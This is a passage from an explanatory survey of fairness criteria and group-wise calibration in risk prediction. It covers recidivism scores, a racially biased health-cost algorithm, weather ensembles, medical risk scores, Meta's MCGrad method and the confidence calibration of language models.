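|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast | 75%, for 40 people in 100 | 56%, for 32 people in 100 |
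| Lower forecast | 33%, for 60 people in 100 | 18%, for 68 people in 100 |

If a court flags everyone with a forecast above 50%, both groups have a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 40%, but precision is 75% in one group and 56% in the other.

### Which criterion matters?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates are the wrong goal. If a court applies the same risk threshold to everyone, error rates will generally differ between groups because their risks are distributed differently. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose the best threshold for detention is 25%. The least harmful way to equalise the false-positive rates is then to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, but its conclusion that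 white defendants would face too strict a threshold requires this order.) The court would detain some white defendants while releasing higher-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often come from their own communities.

They also show that a false-positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better. Combining low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and assigning them all their average risk would eventually equalise the rates, but only when the forecasts for Black defendants were barely better than chance. Charging more Black people with minor drug offences would also lower the rate if the courts released these low-risk defendants before trial, because it would add people who did not reoffend without adding to the number wrongly detained.

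Chouldechova cares about error rates because they determine who bears the penalties. Suppose that defendants rated high risk receive sentences 12 months longer than everyone else. In the example with a precision of 60%, people who would not reoffend serve an average of 4.8 extra months in the group with the higher base rate and 2.1 in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the non-reoffenders in the first group have done nothing to warrant higher scores than those in the second, but they decline to recommend which condition to give up. The philosophers Hu cites disagree. Robert Long argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, while David Gray Grant argues that fairness requires equal error rates.

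The argument against changing the forecasts seems stronger, because a court doesn't have to make its risk estimates worse to reduce the burden on people who would not reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend separating the estimate of risk from the choice of policy. A court might offer rehabilitation instead of detention, or set a higher risk threshold for detaining single parents because detaining them does more social harm.

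Checking finer groups does not remove the conflict between the criteria. Better information reduces it, and accuracy scores can measure the improvement. If 90% of positive predictions were correct and 10% of cases were missed, the false-positive rates in the example would fall from 40% to 10% in one group and from 17% to 4% in the other. But this reasoning depends on the base rates being accurate, and they may differ only because the authorities record one group's outcomes more often.

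### Predicting the wrong outcome

Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a third in the other. Forecasts of 15% and 10% are then calibrated for arrests but wrongly suggest that the groups offend at different rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel call such errors in the recorded outcome perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They suggest predicting outcomes that are less affected, such as arrests for violent offences, whose racial distribution is in line with victims' reports. Errors in the features are easier to handle. If drug arrests overstate the past offending of Black defendants, a model that takes race into account can learn to give those arrests less weight, as long as the outcome is recorded accurately.

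Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a case in which predicting the wrong outcome affected medical care. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with later costs and health for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

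The scores were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues link to poorer access to care and worse relations with the health system.

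They then simulated a selection without this gap. They started with the patients above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the threshold until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The remedy for this error is a better outcome measure. Finer groups or a more accurate forecast of cost would not have corrected it, because even a perfect forecast of cost, which would be calibrated for cost in every group, would still rank Black patients below equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this remedy by training three models in the same way on two thirds of their data, each to predict a different outcome, and examining the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

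| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified patients with high costs and many illnesses, but the proportion of these patients who were Black almost doubled from the first model to the last.

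Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the algorithm's maker, called the study's conclusions misleading because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. The hospital's enrolment records suggest that the other data made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

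The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to retrain the algorithm, using the same data and procedure, to predict an index of cost and health instead of future cost alone. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

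## Group-wise calibration measured in weather, medicine and AI models

In weather forecasting, medicine and machine learning, researchers have repeatedly found forecasts that match event rates overall but are too high in some groups and too low in others. Correcting the forecasts group by group usually reduces these errors on new cases from the same population. It helps little when the errors are already small, and it can make the forecasts worse when the new cases come from a different population. Researchers fixed the groups in advance in some studies and searched for them in others.

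### Weather

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that when experienced American forecasters stated a probability of rain, it rained about that often. This is the classic evidence that people can give calibrated probabilities. But the result pools all weather situations, so these forecasters could still have been overconfident about thunderstorms and too cautious about steady winter rain.

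Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the collection of runs, called an ensemble, as a probability forecast. To check it, meteorologists rank each observed temperature among the temperatures predicted by the runs. In a reliable ensemble all ranks are equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks is flat.

Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of Rank Histograms for Verifying Ensemble Forecasts*, showed with simulated data that an unreliable ensemble can also produce a flat histogram. In the simulation, the observed values follow a normal distribution, and each ensemble comes from one of three wrong distributions, chosen at random. One is half a standard deviation too high, one is half a standard deviation too low, and one has the right average but is 30% too spread out. If the values are temperatures and the ensemble is large, the observations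 fall in the lowest and highest tenths of the forecast distribution this often:

| Ensemble | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Too warm | 22% | 4% |
| Too cold | 4% | 22% |
| Too spread out | 5% | 5% |
| All days | 10% | 10% |

The three errors cancel almost exactly. To reveal them, the meteorologist has to separate the days by something known beforehand, such as wind direction, that indicates which error to expect. Allen, Ferro and Kwasniok (2019), in *Regime-dependent statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, tried this in a simplified model of the atmosphere by correcting the forecasts separately for each regime, a circulation pattern that recurs and persists. This worked considerably better than the standard correction when the distribution of the forecast variable differed between regimes.

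### Medicine

In the largest medical test of group-wise correction, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) examined two established risk scores in Israeli health records. One predicts heart attacks and strokes (1,021,041 patients) and the other bone fractures (1,116,324 patients). The researchers defined subpopulations in advance by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the subpopulations.

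They then applied an adapted version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' correction procedure. They compared the average forecast with the event rate in each subpopulation and measured how much this comparison varied between subpopulations. The variance fell by 98.8% for the heart score and by 94.3% for the fracture score, so the standard deviations fell to about 11% and 24% of their original values. Because this measure uses group averages, it does not by itself show that every forecast value was right within each group.

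Correction worked well here because the scores came from other populations and so had real errors to remove, and because, with a million patients, even fairly small subpopulations contained enough cases to estimate those errors.

Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, audited the program that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma in images of skin lesions. Instead of listing groups in advance, they used Feng and colleagues' test, which searches the data for a miscalibrated group. The search could use each patient's age and sex, the position of the lesion, the hospital and features that the program itself had extracted from the image. One dataset contained 10,982 competition images, 261 of them melanomas. The other contained 603 images from a New York cancer centre, 95 of them melanomas, and also included skin tone.

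The test found both overestimated and underestimated risks in both datasets. On the competition images, the test statistic was 127.3 for overestimation and 8.5 for underestimation. On the hospital images, the two values were almost equal, at 9.3 and 9.5. The statistic grows with both the number of affected cases and the size of the errors, so the value of 127.3 suggests widespread overestimation. This is possibly because the developers added images from earlier competitions to make melanomas less rare in the training data, whereas only 2.4% of the competition test images showed melanomas. In the hospital data, 16% of images did.

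Apart from the forecast itself, age contributed most to the test results in both datasets. Skin tone did not appear to be a strong factor, but this is weak evidence about patients with darker skin, because only 22 of the 603 hospital images came from people with type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale and none from people with types V or VI.

Dominique and colleagues set the test's tolerance to zero, so a rejection shows that some group's forecasts are wrong, but not that the error is large enough to affect treatment. They did not try to correct the forecasts.

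### Is a separate correction step worthwhile?

A correction step needs data that the developer could otherwise use to train the model. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) asked when setting aside data for correction is worthwhile. They tested models ranging from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters on tabular, image and text data, using groups fixed in advance.

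Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups, and a separate multicalibration step added little. The step could help poorly calibrated models, as well as large image and language models. Isotonic regression, which recalibrates the whole population with a single rising curve, often did about as well as methods designed for groups. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that, on some tasks, this simpler approach gave better calibration within groups than holding back training data for a multicalibration step.

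Later results are more favourable to group-wise correction. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The paper reports that engineers would not accept a correction that made the forecasts less accurate, and that they often could not say which groups mattered. MCGrad users therefore list features, such as age and country, instead of groups.

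1. Fit a collection of small decision trees that improve the existing forecasts. The trees can use the listed features and the current forecast.
2. Add the trees' output to the log-odds of the current forecast, and multiply the total by the constant that gives the best fit.
3. Check the result on held-out cases. If the forecasts have improved, return to step 1 with the new forecasts. If not, keep the previous ones.

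A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a person is over 40 and whether the current forecast exceeds 70%. Each final branch therefore combines a group with a range of forecasts, as multicalibration does. Corrections must be repeated because each one moves cases to new forecast values, where new errors may appear. On 6 of 11 public datasets, stopping after one round left more than twice as much multicalibration error as continuing. Some datasets needed more than 20 rounds.

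When the forecasts in a branch are near zero, the sample may contain no events by chance, and the trees would then push those forecasts even lower. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in a branch to be at least 20, which means that branches with more extreme forecasts need more cases. A branch needs 80 cases if every forecast in it is 50% and about 2,000 if every forecast is 1%.

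The public datasets contained between 11,079 and 3.2 million cases, on subjects such as income, credit and medical visits. Tax and colleagues started from a logistic regression and measured the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any group. They checked both the short, predefined list of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used and a large collection that a program generated from combinations of features. The table shows the average reduction in the error.

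| Method | Information about groups | Short list | Large collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | Features only | 54% | 56% |
| Boosted two-level trees | The short list | 51% | 12% |
| Original correction procedure | The short list | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | None | 16% | 10% |

The methods that used the short list did much better on it than on the large collection, so correcting a few named groups helped the others little. MCGrad did equally well on both, although it was not given the short list.

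Tax and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, both on isotonic regression and on the supposed conflict between multicalibration and accuracy. The disagreement may come partly from the measures, since Hansen and colleagues reported the largest smoothed calibration error in any group, whereas the measure used for MCGrad compares each group's error with the amount expected by chance. The starting model also matters, because a logistic regression cannot represent many patterns that trees can. Adding trees would therefore probably have improved its forecasts even if calibration had not been a goal.

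### Results in production

Meta's own models are a harder test for MCGrad because many were already advanced. On one Meta platform, 27 models were boosted trees that engineers had recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. In live tests of each model against a version with MCGrad, the MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of the 27.

MCGrad also improved the ranking of cases in 24 of the 27 models and made no difference in the other three. Platt scaling cannot change the ranking, because it keeps equal forecasts equal and higher forecasts above lower ones. The improvement must therefore have come from separating cases that had similar forecasts but different event rates. In the four models with exact records, the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of ranking quality, rose by between 1% and 33%. The Brier score, available for three of them,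 fell by between 0.5% and 7%.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods. Log loss, in the table below, is the average of −log(q), where q is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred.

| | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower calibration error | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in calibration error | −54% | −58% |
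| Models with lower log loss | 89% | 80% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |

The median log loss changed much less than the calibration error, because log loss also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In the tenth of models with the worst results, the calibration error rose by at least 8% in the first period and 26% in the second. The researchers examined a sample of the models with poor results from the first period and mostly found mistakes in the data. Sometimes the training and test cases clearly came from different populations, or an engineer had weighted the cases in training but not in the test.

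These measures cover the whole population. They show that MCGrad usually improved the forecasts, but the evidence that it reduced errors within groups comes from the public datasets.

### Language models' confidence in their answers

For a language model, the event is often that its answer is correct, and the forecast is its stated or calculated confidence. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for kinds of question on which confidence was too high or too low. They studied twelve models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters that had not had the additional training that turns such models into assistants. Three of the four benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice questions. In the fourth, the model predicted which of two responses a person preferred.

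The researchers used a small neural network to form the groups instead of fixing them in advance. The network took the model's internal representation of each question and placed questions with similar errors close together. To estimate the error on a new question, the researchers averaged the differences between outcome and confidence over nearby training questions. They penalised arrangements that left a question with too few neighbours. Without this penalty, the network could isolate each question, and a single outcome would then be counted as a systematic error.

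They then used separate test questions to compare regions where the estimated error exceeded 5 percentage points in either direction. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse region was at least 6 points higher than the error across all questions. These regions contained 41% of the test questions on average.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how large a gap such a search finds by chance. They shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data and repeated the whole search 20 times for each of six combinations. The original searches found gaps of 5 to 13.5 points, while the searches on shuffled data found average gaps of 0 to 6 points. The real gap was larger in every case. But for the model with the 13.5-point gap, the searches on shuffled data still found an average gap of 6 points, so the raw gap overstates the evidence for a hidden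 pattern.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which use only the confidence, improved calibration over all questions but often made it worse where it had been good. A correction based on the estimated local errors reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without this side effect. The comparison somewhat favours the local correction, because the same estimates were used to make the corrections and to define the regions. The local correction outperformed isotonic regression most when the estimated errors varied most between questions.

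### Topics and reasoning

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) built their groups before correcting the forecasts. They used one model, Qwen3-8B, and evaluated the corrections on 14,609 answers from four benchmarks. MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice questions, while TriviaQA and PopQA require short factual answers. The initial forecast was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

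Clustering the questions produced between 27 and 42 overlapping topic groups per benchmark. Another ten groups came from the model's written reasoning. A second language model read the reasoning, without seeing whether the final answer was right, and answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or seriously considered more than one answer.

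One result shows why they added the reasoning groups. After correction by topic, 87 answers about computer security had confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct, so they appeared well calibrated. But 50% of the 34 answers whose reasoning had considered several possibilities were correct, compared with 91% of the other 53. These are small numbers from an example chosen as an illustration, so the benchmark-wide results are stronger evidence. The table gives the Brier scores on answers not used for the correction.

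| Groups used for correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Correcting all answers together accounted for 65% to 86% of the total improvement, which agrees with Hansen and colleagues' finding that simple recalibration achieves much of what is possible. But this correction did not make the forecasts informative. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 83% would have a Brier score of 0.139, almost the same as the 0.137 in the table. The reasoning groups reduced the score further because they separated answers that were likely to be right from the rest.

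Topics mattered most on PopQA. After the overall correction, the worst topic still had a squared calibration error of 0.436, a typical gap of 66 percentage points. Correction by topic reduced this to 0.090, or 30 points, and correction by reasoning alone only to 0.192. On MMLU, the worst topic had an error of about 0.03 after any of the three group-wise corrections. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an error that large by chance in a topic with 40 answers, so it is unclear from these figures which correction was best for the worst topic.

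The reasoning groups are useful as long as the forecasts in each group have errors in common, even if the reasoning doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. The quality of the labels does matter. When a much smaller model answered the ten questions, correcting by reasoning alone lost almost all of its advantage over correcting by topic on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics still improved the Brier score on all four benchmarks.

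### AI forecasts of public events

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied forecasts of real events by 70 AI forecasters. The questions came from ForecastBench, which collects unresolved questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and datasets. They divided the forecasters into 16 comparison groups whose members had all answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. In 11 groups, a weighted combination of forecasts from two weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model. The combinations were generally well calibrated, and the gains in accuracy varied by question category.

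These results do not show calibration within each category, because the calibration error is calculated across questions on all subjects. Overconfidence about elections could offset underconfidence about share prices.

### When correction does nothing or does harm

The smallest public dataset used to test MCGrad, which covered medical visits, showed only weak evidence of miscalibration before correction, and MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8%. Methods without MCGrad's safeguards can fit noise and introduce new errors. The original correction procedure increased the error on the large collection of groups in four of the 11 datasets, and isotonic regression did so in three.

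Adding groups to the list can also make the final forecasts worse. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of case.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Initial forecast | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Corrected for cases 1 and 2 as a group | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Corrected for that group and the whole population | 80% | 80% | 80% |

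With only one group on the list, the procedure corrects cases 1 and 2 separately, because their forecasts differ. If the analyst adds the whole population, the largest available improvement is to raise cases 1 and 3 together to 80%, their average rate. Case 2 already has that forecast, so the procedure can no longer correct it separately from case 1. At the example's loose tolerance, the procedure stops there. The average squared distance from the true rates is 0.24, compared with 0.05 with only one group. The original guarantee still holds, since each correction reduces the squared error, but choosing the largest immediate improvement does not always produce the best final forecasts.

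The corrections did the most harm when applied to a different population from the one they were fitted on. Fedorova and colleagues fitted each correction on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another, giving 12 combinations.

| Groups used for correction | Combinations in which the Brier score became worse |
|---|---|
| All answers together | 5 of 12 |
| Topics | 3 of 12 |
| Reasoning | 1 of 12 |
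| Topics and reasoning | 1 of 12 |

Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of the PopQA questions, so a correction fitted on MMLU raises confidence far too high for PopQA. Applying topic-based corrections from MMLU to PopQA worsened the Brier score from 0.382 to 0.468. Corrections based on the model's written reasoning reduced it to 0.245, perhaps because doubt in the reasoning signals error on both benchmarks, while MMLU's topics may fit PopQA's questions poorly.

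Checking on held-out data, as MCGrad does, prevents this kind of harm only if the held-out cases resemble future ones. Tax and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards may fail when the relation between features and outcomes changes. New outcomes from the target population are the more reliable remedy. In all 12 combinations, the correction based on topics and reasoning had a lower Brier score when the researchers fitted it on the same benchmark they applied it to.
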